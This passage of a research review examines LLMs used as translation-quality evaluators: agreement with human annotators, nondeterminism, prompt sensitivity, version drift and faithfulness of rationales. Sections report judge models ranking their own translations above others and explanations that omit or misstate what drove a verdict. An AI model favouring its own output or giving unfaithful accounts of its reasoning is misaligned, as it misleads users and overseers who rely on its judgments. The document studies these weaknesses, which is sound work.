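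Popov and colleagues describe this as under-rating by both humans and models. For the experts, it probably reflects disagreement more than leniency, since any of the three could have supplied the gold annotation. The errors that one expert graded 4 or 5 are that expert's harshest judgments, and another expert will often grade the same errors lower.

GPT-5.4 marked 1.55 major errors per segment, compared with 1.01 for an expert, so it isn't lenient overall. Yet it gave low severity grades to some errors that the experts considered major. Lowering the threshold for a warning would catch more of these, but it would also produce more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 marked only 0.77 major errors per segment, so leniency is a more plausible explanation in its case.

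How serious an error is also depends on what the text is for. A small change in wording that a reader of a news article would barely notice could change the answer to a multiple-choice question. When developers translate a test to see how well a model works in another language, such errors can make the model look worse than it is. *Quantifying Translation Errors* (2026) cites a study by Plaza and colleagues, who found that mistranslations in a Spanish version of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 6–13%. Up to 60% of GPT-4's failures were directly linked to translation errors.

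### Error categories and error-free segments

Models agree with people best on common types of error. These are any-overlap F1 scores on the 70 language pairs when both annotators also had to choose the same category:

| Category | Two humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 29 | 30 | 12–21 |
| Omission | 24 | 20 | 2–11 |
| Awkward style | 13 | 6 | 3–7 |
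| Grammar | 10 | 9 | 6–9 |
| Punctuation | 18 | 4 | 2–5 |
| Untranslated text | 21 | 9 | 8–10 |
| Date format | 25 | 13 | 8–11 |
| Time format | 22 | 7 | 5–7 |

Gemini matched human agreement on mistranslations and came close on grammar. It did much worse on punctuation and on date and time formats, which seem like easier problems. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that models see few examples of the rarer error types in training. Requiring the category to match may also lower agreement, because a model could mark a wrongly formatted date but call it a mistranslation. Ordinary software can check many punctuation and date rules more cheaply than an LLM can.

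Models and people both have trouble agreeing on which translations contain no errors. On the 70 pairs, two humans had an F1 of only 18 for identifying error-free segments, while Gemini scored 15 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0. On the 2023 data, two humans scored 10 and Qwen3.5 scored 15. Text length is probably a major reason for these low scores. In several paragraphs of good translation, one annotator will often find a phrase to improve that another would leave alone.

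Agreement was higher on the 2025 ESA data, with 47 for two humans, 37 for Gemini and 5 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's scores suggest that it marks something in nearly every translation. A company couldn't use it to decide which translations to publish unchecked, because almost all of them would go to an editor.

The WMT26 organizers (2026) chose the Matthews correlation coefficient to score the new task of finding error-free segments. The coefficient is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. An evaluator that calls every segment error-free gets no credit, even if most segments are.

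### Low-resource languages and wrong dialects

Almaghout and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the translations in WMT's 2025 English–Egyptian Arabic data were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The human annotators consistently gave these translations 0, and their agreement with each other was high (alpha above 0.90). The models gave the same translations high scores because the content was accurate, although they were prompted to give 0 for the wrong language or variety. The models' agreement with the annotators was negative, meaning worse than chance.

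Lavie and colleagues measured the same weakness differently. They defined a catastrophic translation as one that a human had scored below 10 out of 100, then chose the score threshold at which each evaluator best detected such translations. On Egyptian Arabic, a second human reached an F1 of 98, GPT-4.1 reached 84 and Claude 4 reached 77. A baseline that saw only the English source reached 76. Catastrophic translations were so common that an evaluator could get about that score by rejecting every translation. Claude 4's result therefore shows almost no ability to tell catastrophic translations from the rest.

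The models also fell behind the second human on two other languages where systems had produced the wrong kind of text:

| | Second human | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 84 | 77 |
| English–Serbian | 86 | 74 | 73 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 78 | 39 | 61 |
| English–Icelandic | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| English–Estonian | 24 | 23 | 19 |
| English–Russian | 13 | 15 | 16 |

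On Icelandic and Russian, where the wrong language wasn't a major issue, both models did slightly better than the second human. So in this test, they seem to struggle mainly with recognizing the wrong language variety rather than with recognizing terrible translations in general. Some of these cases are easy to catch without an LLM. For example, the Serbian translations were supposed to be in Cyrillic, and a few lines of code can detect Latin letters. Telling Egyptian Arabic from Modern Standard Arabic is harder because both use the same script.

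The lack of a common standard makes it hard to judge models on the least-resourced languages. On English–Maasai, the two rounds of human annotation agreed closely, with a character-based F1 of 93, probably because annotators marked many segments in full. Almaghout and colleagues found very low agreement on the scores for the same language pair, both among humans and between humans and models. Neither result establishes whether people can reliably find individual errors in Maasai, so there is little to compare a model with.

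The larger xCOMET, a trained model, did better than the LLM-based submissions on some smaller European languages. Its F1 on Icelandic was 28.7, against 22.3 for GemSpanEval and 14.6 for Tagged Span Annotation. A second human annotator scored 38.2. xCOMET also led on Estonian and Serbian, so a newer or larger LLM isn't always the best choice for a language with little data.

WMT26 includes Egyptian Arabic again and adds several languages with few speakers, including Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian. Its gold annotations use the cESA protocol, while the 2025 data used ESA and MQM. A change in F1 from 2025 could therefore be due to the different annotation protocol as well as the evaluators. The human scores on the new data will again matter as much as the models' scores.

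## Whether the verdict changes when it should not

Most comparisons with human annotators use one error list per translation. But the evaluator may return a different list if someone runs it again, rewords the prompt, or shows the translation next to a competing one. The verdict should stay the same in each case because the translation hasn't changed. Researchers have tested most of these variations, though usually by comparing scores rather than the marked words.

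### Ten runs on one headline

In *GEMBA-MQM V2*, Junczys-Dowmunt (2025) ran the same evaluator ten times on every segment. The evaluator was GPT-4.1-mini, with a prompt based on GEMBA-MQM and a temperature of 0.4. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The penalty was 25 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one.

One segment was the headline "Siso's depictions of land, water center new gallery exhibition", about an artist whose pictures of land and water are the focus of a new show. The German translation turned "water center" into a noun, *Wasserzentrum*, and dropped the word "exhibition". These are the ten results:

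| Number of runs | Critical | Major | Minor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −11 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −55 |

Every run listed two or three errors, so most of the difference in scores comes from the severity ratings. If critical errors carried the same penalty as major ones, the scores would range only from −6 to −15. A company that sends every translation scoring below −25 to an editor would have flagged this headline in two runs out of ten. For some segments in WMT's 2024 data, the best and worst scores were several hundred points apart.

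Junczys-Dowmunt combined the ten scores into one by dropping those more than two standard deviations from the mean, sorting the rest from best to worst, and giving them weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The headline's combined score is −8.5. Junczys-Dowmunt chose the weights to favour lenient runs, because LLM evaluators often list errors that aren't there. But this German headline makes little sense, so the two harsh runs were arguably closer to the truth, and the method discarded one of them and gave the other a weight of 1/9.

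On the 2024 data, the combined score had an average correlation with human judgment of 0.728, the highest of any metric in the comparison. The single runs that Junczys-Dowmunt lists reached 0.716 to 0.723. The gain came from scoring individual segments. Junczys-Dowmunt writes that combining helped in every category, but in all three language pairs some single runs ranked translation systems better than the combination did. Random differences between runs largely cancel out in a system's average, which covers hundreds of segments, but they don't cancel out for an editor who looks at one segment from one run.

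The ten runs don't show whether the model marked the same words each time, because it was prompted for short descriptions instead of spans. This would be easy to measure by treating one run as the gold annotation and scoring another against it. Some indirect evidence comes from Popov and colleagues, who merged three runs of one model at different temperatures. The merged list had a recall of 57.0, compared with 51.5 for a single run of GPT-5.4, their default model. Different runs therefore probably find partly different errors, although the merging model may have contributed to the gain.

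### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, write that this setting makes their evaluator's judgments reproducible. But they used a model on OpenAI's servers, where the same prompt can get different answers even at temperature 0.

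The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

An LLM adds up many numbers to compute the probability of each token. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a different order changes the results only slightly, but that this can change which token is most probable when two are almost tied. If those tokens are "major" and "minor", the severity rating changes, and the model writes the rest of its answer to match the new rating.

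Willison (2025) quotes an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changes in batch size as the main reason hosted models' answers vary. Batch size changes with the number of requests on the server, which users can neither see nor control. Setting a random seed doesn't solve the problem because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a seed fixes the random choices but not the arithmetic. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may get slightly different answers.

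Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much scores still vary at temperature 0, using student essays rather than translations. Twelve LLMs scored the same essays several times at a temperature of 0.7, and eleven of them also scored a sample at temperature 0. The lower setting removed between 38% and 100% of each model's variance between runs. Only one model gave exactly the same scores every time.

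Organizations that run an open model themselves can get identical answers by using software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got the same output from Qwen3-8B 1,000 times in a row this way, but lost about 61.5% of the processing speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a later version with a slowdown of about 34%. That slowdown may be acceptable for an evaluator whose decisions someone might later have to reconstruct.

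### Rewording the prompt or changing the demonstrations

In the 2024 study PrExMe, Leiter and Eger tried more than 720 prompt templates with open models that scored translations and summaries. According to Popov and colleagues' summary of the study, seemingly minor changes to the prompt or the output format could alter an evaluator's behaviour.

Popov and colleagues tested the same thing for error marking. They gave GPT-5.2 three versions of the RATE instructions, which all asked for the same kind of annotation. They then repeated the test with two demonstrations added to each version. These are the F1 scores for error spans:

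| Instructions | No demonstrations | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Short task description | 34.2 | 45.7 |
| Full category definitions | 31.2 | 44.9 |
| Full definitions with short examples | 39.3 | 44.8 |

The wording of the instructions made a difference of 8 points without demonstrations, but less than 1 point with them. The demonstrations seem to show what counts as an error more clearly than the definitions do. Without demonstrations, the instructions that worked best for marking errors were the worst of the three for choosing the better of two translations (56.7%, against 58.3% and 59.7%), so a prompt that suits one task may not suit another.

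Results also vary with the choice of demonstrations. Popov and colleagues drew five random sets each of one, two, four and eight demonstrations. The average result hardly depended on the number, but results varied noticeably more from draw to draw with one demonstration than with two or more, where they were broadly stable. One example can cover only a few kinds of error, and the model may pick up its peculiarities. Two well-chosen examples covered about 85% of RATE's categories and severity levels.

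Rewording a rubric can also change how strict one model is compared with another. When Sunkavalli had the models score essays with a paraphrased rubric, their order from most lenient to harshest stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. The rank correlation between the original and new orders was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English (1 would mean the order did not change).

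### More text at once, or a second translation

Domhan and Zhu, in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, found that models listed fewer errors in the same translations when the input was longer. They gave several models WMT translations as single segments, as whole documents, and in random groups of five documents. An evaluator should find at least as many errors in a whole document as in the same text split into pieces, since the context can only reveal more problems.

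With a GEMBA-MQM prompt, DeepSeek-V3 listed about 73,000 errors when it read one document at a time, but only about 37,000 when it read five at a time. These counts are estimates based on the running times and speeds that Domhan and Zhu report. The model's accuracy at ranking translation systems fell from 82.0% with one document to 72.6% with five. Domhan and Zhu suspect that the models have learned to keep their answers short. Almost all answers in a large collection of chatbot conversations were under 516 tokens, while a full list of the errors in one document took about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists for whole documents averaged about 300 tokens.

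One proposed remedy is to show the model the full document but ask about one sentence at a time. DeepSeek-V3 then marked roughly 145,000 errors whether it was given one document or five, and its ranking accuracy was 85.0% with one and 86.6% with five. A larger count isn't necessarily an improvement, because some of the extra errors could be false alarms. The method can't detect that a whole sentence is missing from the translation, because it only asks about sentences that are there.

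Human annotators often see several translations of the same text side by side. Popov and colleagues tried this with three LLM evaluators by putting two translations in one prompt and asking for a separate error list for each. The models marked fewer errors, but a larger share of their marks were correct. For Gemini 3 Flash, precision rose from 49.1 to 53.7 and recall fell from 38.9 to 32.5. It found 56.4% of major errors, down from 62.2% when it saw each translation alone, possibly because it concentrated on the differences between the two. The comparison helped it choose the better translation, which it did in 73.3% of cases, up from 68.0%.

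Reversing the order of the two translations made no statistically significant difference, but averages can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, position consistency, for evaluators that pick the better of two translations. It is the share of pairs for which the evaluator gives the same verdict after the translations swap places. If the evaluator picks whichever translation comes first both times, it is responding to the position rather than the text.

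### New versions of the same model

Providers often offer a model under a general name, such as GPT-4o, and change which version that name refers to. In December 2024, Junczys-Dowmunt got good results with GPT-4o. In May 2025, the model offered under the same name gave results so much worse that Junczys-Dowmunt considered it unsuitable for evaluation. Going back to an older version with a fixed date restored the original results. Kim and colleagues used a fixed-date version of GPT-4.1-mini from the start, which is the safer choice. But, as Popov and colleagues note, providers may withdraw old versions.

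Openly announced updates cause similar problems. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. The average score changed significantly every time:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
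| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Claude Sonnet 4 also became unavailable on the platform before the study was finished. The changes may be larger or smaller in translation, but the problem would be the same. A company that tracks translation quality over several months could see a sudden drop on the day its evaluator changes, even if the translations are as good as before.

Sunkavalli recommends scoring a fixed set of texts with both versions before switching. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes reliably, but detecting the smallest change required about 100. A translation company could do the same with segments its linguists have already annotated, and compare the marked errors as well as the scores.

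### Who produced the translation

The verdict should also not depend on who made the translation. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 favour their own translations from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English. They defined self-bias as

self-bias = rank a model gives itself − average rank the other models give it

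In the main test, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 each wrote source texts, which all three then translated. The model that had written the texts judged the translations. Claude gave itself an average rank of 1.12, where lower is better. Its average rank in the tests run by the other two was 1.67, so its self-bias was −0.55. All three models placed themselves first, and Gemini and GPT-4.1 both placed Claude last.

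Part of this bias comes from the source texts, since a model may write sentences that it finds easy to translate. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues also had MetricX, a trained metric, judge the translations of the same kind of texts:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, MetricX judges | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Model writes the texts and judges | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

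Most of GPT-4.1's bias toward itself was present before it judged anything, while most of Claude's appeared only when Claude was the judge. The models also favoured themselves when judging translations of texts written by people.

These results are limited to languages with little data, which Xu and colleagues chose because the three models translate widely used languages almost equally well, making bias hard to measure there. The study also uses the other models' evaluations as the standard, and those models may be biased too. It compares rankings, so it doesn't show whether a model misses its own errors or grades them more leniently.

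A model that prefers its own answer may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) looked at tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the self-preference of strong models was justified. Unjustified preference persisted mainly where the model was bad at the task. If the same holds for translation, the risk of unjustified preference is greatest for languages that the model handles poorly, where users also have the fewest alternatives.

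Using a different model from the same company may not avoid the problem. *Play Favorites* (2025), which did not test translation, found that GPT and Claude models tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family. Anyone choosing between translation systems should therefore use an evaluator from a company that has no system in the comparison, or check the result with one.

### Two kinds of human translation

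FACET, the evaluator that Kim and colleagues entered at WMT26, raises a related question about human translations. It prompts GPT-4.1-mini three times, once for accuracy, once for fluency, and once for the consistent use of names and terms across the document. Software then adds up the severities of all the errors. Kim and colleagues used the scores to rank up to 31 systems in each of 21 language pairs, including two kinds of human translation.

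Post-edited translations, which are machine output corrected by a person, ranked first or second in all six language pairs that included them, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3 across seven pairs, behind systems such as GPT 5.5, which averaged 4.6. The two averages mostly cover different languages, but Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese included both kinds of human translation. In both pairs, the post-edited version ranked 1st and the one written from scratch ranked 15th.

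Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. FACET may be giving higher scores to polished work than to first drafts, in which case the ranking would be right. Or an LLM without a reference translation may favor text that stays close to the structure of the source, as post-edited machine translation does, and penalize the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. They had no human annotations to decide between the two.

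The first reading is plausible because expert linguists in the RATE study also rated the best systems above a human translator on accuracy. They rated the human higher on fluency, though, so a low overall rank for the human would still need explaining. If the second reading is correct, an agency that used FACET to check its translators would penalize idiomatic work and reward literal work. Annotators who don't know where each translation came from could settle the question by checking the errors that FACET marked in the translations written from scratch.

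### Whether the parts of one answer agree

A single answer can also be internally inconsistent, meaning that its score, severities and rationale don't fit together. In the first run on the Siso headline, Junczys-Dowmunt's evaluator rated the missing word "exhibition" as a critical error. The prompt defines critical errors as those that inhibit comprehension, but the evaluator's explanation was only that the German doesn't indicate that the gallery is holding an exhibition. Losing that detail fits "major" or "minor" better.

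The prompt may encourage such mismatches. Its demonstration labels one error as grammar but describes the word as "a bit awkward", although the prompt has a separate category for awkward style.

If the model gives its own score, a program can flag inconsistencies, such as a translation with a major error and a score of 98. A middling score for a translation with no marked errors is harder to judge, because ESA allows it. Checking whether a rationale fits the error's severity rating requires a person or another model.

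Scores for different criteria can also agree too closely. A model that rates accuracy and fluency in one answer may let a general impression influence both, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli found that asking about each criterion in a separate call roughly halved this effect in essay scoring. It is unclear whether models show more of it than trained human raters, because the study's two comparisons gave opposite results. The effect matters to a developer who wants to know whether a system's weakness is accuracy or style.

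### Stable but wrong

Consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. For nine of the twelve models in Sunkavalli's study, a single call gave scores that were reproducible by the study's standard, even at a temperature of 0.7. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 189 points lower than the human graders on average, and averaging more calls would have made its scores more precise but just as low. Correcting for the average difference between the models and human graders on 100 essays helped more, reducing the typical error across models from 191 to 160 points. The remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which no general correction can remove.

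Error lists can also be consistent and wrong. The models that accepted Modern Standard Arabic in place of Egyptian Arabic made the same mistake across many translations, and they would probably have given the same high scores if run again. When an evaluator scores a segment −6 in one run and −50 in the next, a user can see that the segment needs a closer look. To find a mistake that the evaluator repeats every time, someone has to compare its error list with the translation.

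## Whether the explanation is true and accounts for the verdict

The rationale for a marked error can be supported (true) without being faithful (the model's real reason), or the reverse. Suppose the tablet sentence, "Nehmen Sie zweimal täglich eine halbe Tablette", is mistranslated as "Take two tablets daily", and an evaluator gives the translation a low score because it is terse, but writes that the source prescribes half a tablet twice a day. The rationale is supported, since the dose is wrong, but it isn't faithful. The evaluator might also mark down "Take ½ tablet twice daily", which is just as terse but correct.

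Suppose an evaluator is given the correct translation "Take half a tablet twice a day" but misreads "zweimal täglich" in the source as "every two days". It marks "twice a day" as an error and gives the supposed difference as its reason. This rationale is faithful because the misreading did lead to the verdict, but it is unsupported because "zweimal täglich" means "twice a day".

### Checking reasons against the text

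Xu and colleagues sorted the failures in InstructScore's error reports into ten types. These are the rates for seven of them:

| Failure | Rate |
|---|---|
| The marked words aren't in the translation | 8.2% |
| The category doesn't fit the explanation | 5.2% |
| The supposed error isn't an error | 2.3% |
| The report lists the same error twice | 1.8% |
| The wrong phrase and its correction don't correspond | 1.4% |
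| The marked words don't fit the explanation | 1.2% |
| One mark covers several errors | 0.2% |

The other three types are explanations that refer to words missing from the translation, wrong severities, and wrong explanations of real errors. One of these is much more common, at 27.6%.

Some of these failures are contradictions within the report, which a reader can notice without knowing the source language. In one report, InstructScore marked "inspection wells" but then explained why "convex" was wrong. Software can catch other failures, such as when InstructScore flagged the phrase "whole family loves reading", which occurred only in the reference. A text search of the translation would have exposed the mistake.

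Three graduate students also rated InstructScore's reports on 100 Chinese–English translations. They judged 75.6% of the explanations correct before the second round of training and 86.1% after it. However, the raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.39 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). After the training, one rater's average score for the reports rose by 3 points and another's by 19.

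InstructScore isn't given the source text, so its explanations can only be right about how a translation differs from the reference. In one report, it marks "lush-flavored" as added information because the reference has "rich". The words do differ, but only the Chinese source could show whether the translation is wrong.

The quality of xTower's explanations depends on the error marks it receives. In *xTower*, six annotators rated how well each explanation related to the marked words, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for fully related. The average was about 4.4 when people had marked the errors and about 3.5 when xCOMET had. The paper also estimates how often good and bad marks led to good and bad explanations:

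| | Explanation rated 4 or higher | Explanation rated below 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The marked words contain an error | 31.3% | 14.1% |
| The marked words are correct | 27.8% | 26.8% |

More than half of the marks were false alarms. In about half of those cases, xTower's explanation said so, for instance by describing a marked German phrase as correct and idiomatic. In the rest, it tended to find fault anyway, for example writing that a hyphen "could be seen as stylistically awkward". About 41% of all explanations got a low rating.

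A high rating doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true, because the annotators rated how well it related to the marked words. One translated German headline kept the English words "Indian Govt". xTower's explanation described them as a transliteration that is grammatically incorrect in German, and the paper counts this explanation as accurate. The actual problem is that the words are untranslated. The mistake would matter little to an editor, since xTower also suggested the right replacement, but a developer who counts types of error could classify this one as grammatical.

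The annotators also found xTower's explanations helpful, with averages of 4.4 to 4.6 for understanding the error and 3.3 to 3.9 for writing a better translation. But they rated helpfulness only for errors that people had marked, and only where the explanations had scored at least 4 for relatedness. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how helpful xTower is when xCOMET marks the errors.

Kasner and colleagues manually checked 216 annotations from six LLMs and found 50.5% of the reasons fully correct and another 12.5% partly correct. For reasoning models, 58.3% were fully correct. Some of the wrong reasons covered only part of the problem, and others were based on a misreading of the data, such as a claim that wind speed measurements were missing when they were there.

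These annotations covered propaganda articles and texts generated from data. Kasner and colleagues left translations out of the manual check because they couldn't read most of the target languages. They also sampled error categories evenly, so rare categories count for more than they would in normal use. When they checked 108 human annotations of the generated texts in the same way, 45.3% were fully correct, so the task itself was evidently hard.

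### Using another model to check the reasons

Human checks are slow, so Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate Remedy-R's explanations of 900 translations from 0 to 100. The average was 76.9 for the smallest Remedy-R model, 78.3 for the middle one and 79.5 for the largest. They call this a faithfulness score, but in their prompt they define a faithful explanation as one whose key claims have support in the source or the translation. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to lower the rating for invented content, misquoted words and errors reported without evidence.

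GPT-4o-mini's score therefore measures support. The prompt doesn't cover how Remedy-R arrived at its verdict, and the test couldn't reveal it. If a translator wrote the same explanation without seeing Remedy-R's score, GPT-4o-mini would have no basis for rating it differently.

An explanation can also do well on this test while leaving out the most important error. In the paper's example of a Remedy-R evaluation, the English speaker can "buy fewer things that are more expensive". The German translation says "weniger teure Dinge kaufen", which most readers would understand as "buy less expensive things", almost the opposite. Remedy-R correctly criticizes two other phrases but not this one. A model that checks only the claims in the explanation would not detect this omission.

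The checking model can also make the same mistakes as the evaluator. If both misread "zweimal täglich" as "every two days", the checker will approve the false reason. GPT-4o-mini is not especially good at finding translation errors, judging by its low F1 before Hrabal and colleagues fine-tuned it. Tan and colleagues do not compare its ratings with human ones, so an average of almost 80 could mean that most explanations contain a small flaw or that one in five is worthless.

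Tan and colleagues also tested the explanations by giving them to Qwen2.5 models that were revising their own translations. These are the average gains on xCOMET's 100-point scale:

| Qwen2.5 model | No comments | Remedy-R's comments | xTower's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 14 billion | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The gains show that the comments from both Remedy-R and xTower contain useful information about the translations, but not that either set explains how an evaluator reached its verdict. Tan and colleagues take the gains as evidence that Remedy-R's explanations are faithful as well as useful, but xTower's comments helped about as much, and they explain errors that xCOMET marked. xTower has no access to how xCOMET arrived at those marks, so it can only generate a plausible explanation.

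### Testing whether a reason is the real one

To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see whether the verdict changes. One way is to correct the error named in the rationale and have the model judge the translation again. If the wrong dose was the only reason for the low score of "Take two tablets daily", then "Take half a tablet twice a day" should get a perfect score. If the score is still low, something else contributed to the first verdict.

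*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a similar test for models that sort texts into two classes. The model proposes a change to the text that should reverse its decision, and the researchers check whether it does. They run the check in a new conversation so that the model's earlier answer can't influence the new one. A translation evaluator needs the same precaution, since a model that can see the dose error it reported may treat the corrected translation as free of errors. The correction should also change nothing else in the sentence, or it won't be clear which change raised the score. MQM-APE, a method for filtering error lists, also corrects the listed errors, but to find out which of them matter.

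Researchers can also change something that the rationale doesn't mention. The Counterfactual Test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the new word, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a refinement that measures whether explanations mention words with a large effect on the answer more often than words with a small one.

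In the tablet sentence, a researcher could replace "daily" with "every day". The dose would be wrong in the same way, so the verdict should stay the same. If the severity drops from major to minor and the rationale still mentions only the dose, the wording influenced the verdict without appearing in the rationale. A rationale that comments on every word would pass this test easily, so researchers also need to check how much of the translation the rationale covers.

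A third test is to remove the source. A reader who sees only "Take two tablets daily" can't know that the dose is wrong. If the evaluator still marks those words as a mistranslation without the German text, it can't have compared the translation with the source, even if its explanation describes a comparison.

All of these tests have to allow for random variation like that in Junczys-Dowmunt's ten runs on one headline. A researcher should therefore have the model judge each version several times and check whether the results differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

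A literature search found no study that tests a translation evaluator's rationales by correcting the error they name or by changing something they don't mention. Both tests would need only a few extra queries per translation. Researchers have tried removing the source text, but they looked at error lists and scores instead of rationales.

### Judging accuracy without the source

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, gave LLMs a translation on its own, with the source, with a reference, or with both. They used the AutoMQM method on 3,200 English–German and 3,200 Chinese–English translations. These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, on a scale from 0 to 1:

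| Input besides the translation | Accuracy errors: precision | Accuracy errors: recall | Accuracy errors: F1 | F1 for words in major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Source | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Reference | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Source and reference | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

A model can only guess at accuracy errors without the source or a reference. Yet GPT-3.5's F1 was slightly higher without the source than with it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't make full use of the source text.

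Giving GPT-3.5 the source text did have some effect. It listed roughly half as many accuracy errors, a larger share of them agreed with the human annotation, and it got better at finding the words in major errors. The measure for accuracy errors compares only their number in each translation, not their location, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5 marked the same words with and without the source.

When the models gave only a score, adding the source raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at ranking translation systems from 75.9% to 87.6%. But it lowered the accuracy of the three smallest models, for example from 67.5% to 59.1% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model without the source judges how fluent the translation is. Fluent translations are often accurate too, so this works better than guessing. It fails when a translation is fluent but wrong, such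 as "Take two tablets daily" when the source says something else.

Even with the source, the models missed serious errors. Huang and colleagues picked 50 English–German translations, each with a critical error that should be easy to find, such as a wrong number, a wrong name or a missing negation. GPT-3.5 marked the whole error in 55% of them and the largest Llama 2 model in 75%, and both also marked many correct words. Fine-tuning a small Llama 2 model on human MQM annotations improved its scores overall, but the model still generally did better with a reference alone than with the source.

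These models are several generations old, and later results suggest that newer ones make much better use of the source. Tan and colleagues gave evaluators fluent sentences unrelated to the source, which an evaluator that relied on fluency would score highly. Without a reference, a GPT-4 evaluator gave them an average of about 1 out of 100, the largest Remedy-R model gave them 3.5, and CometKiwi, a trained metric, gave them 42.

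Unrelated sentences are an extreme case, and a model that rejects them could still miss a wrong dose. But Perrella and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked errors in Chinese–English translations about as well as human annotators, without reference translations. It would be hard to do that by judging fluency alone, so Huang and colleagues' result probably no longer describes the best models. Their experiment is still worth repeating on any evaluator an organization plans to rely on, especially for languages the model handles less well.

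### Evidence from other tasks

Outside translation, several studies have found that models' explanations leave out what most influenced their answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures how much each piece of information in a question affects the answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions it. In one medical question, the patient's living conditions and medical history had the largest effect on a Claude model's answers, but its explanations often omitted both. They always mentioned the physical examination results, which had very little effect. Those results influenced GPT-3.5's answers most, but most of its explanations left them out.

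A doctor could find every statement in either explanation true and still misunderstand what the answer depended on. A translation evaluator's explanation could mislead an editor in the same way. For example, the evaluator might give a low score mainly because of unusual word order but attribute the score to a minor preposition error.

A model's stated reason may not be faithful even when the model writes it before its answer. In the tests by Kasner and colleagues, GPT-4o had to give the reason first, but it sometimes wrote that a passage was correct and then marked it as an error. In one case, the reason was that the description of a game's duration "aligns with the data", so the mark can't have followed from it. One possible cause is the output format, because once the model had started an entry in the error list, it had to fill in the remaining fields, even if it had just found no error.

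The rates of unfaithful explanations in other tasks may not apply to translation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests only decisions between two classes and warns that the results may not extend to open-ended text. An error list involves many decisions, including which errors to mention, where each one is and how serious it is, so the same list can contain both faithful and unfaithful explanations.

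The tests can still be used on translation evaluators, because they only require changing the input and comparing the verdicts. The studies also give good reason not to assume that an evaluator's rationale is faithful just because it is correct and well written.

### Whether the list produces the score

When software computes the score with the MQM formula, only the number of errors and their severities count, so the rationales can improve without affecting the score, as happened with InstructScore. If the model gives its own score after listing errors, the list may influence the score, or the model may arrive at both independently. In 2023 studies by Lu and colleagues and by Fernandes and colleagues, models ranked systems somewhat better when they listed errors first, which is the main evidence for an influence. But software or a separate query counted the errors in those experiments, so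 they compared two ways of getting a score and don't show whether a model that writes a list and a score in one answer bases the score on the list.

The gain also depends on the model. Huang and colleagues compared listing errors with asking for a score on Chinese–English translations, giving the models the source but no reference. For GPT-3.5, the correlation with human scores for individual segments was 0.29 with a list and 0.19 without one. For the largest Llama 2 model, it was 0.17 with a list and 0.22 without. The Llama 2 difference is harder to interpret because they used a chat-trained version for the score and a version without chat training for the list.

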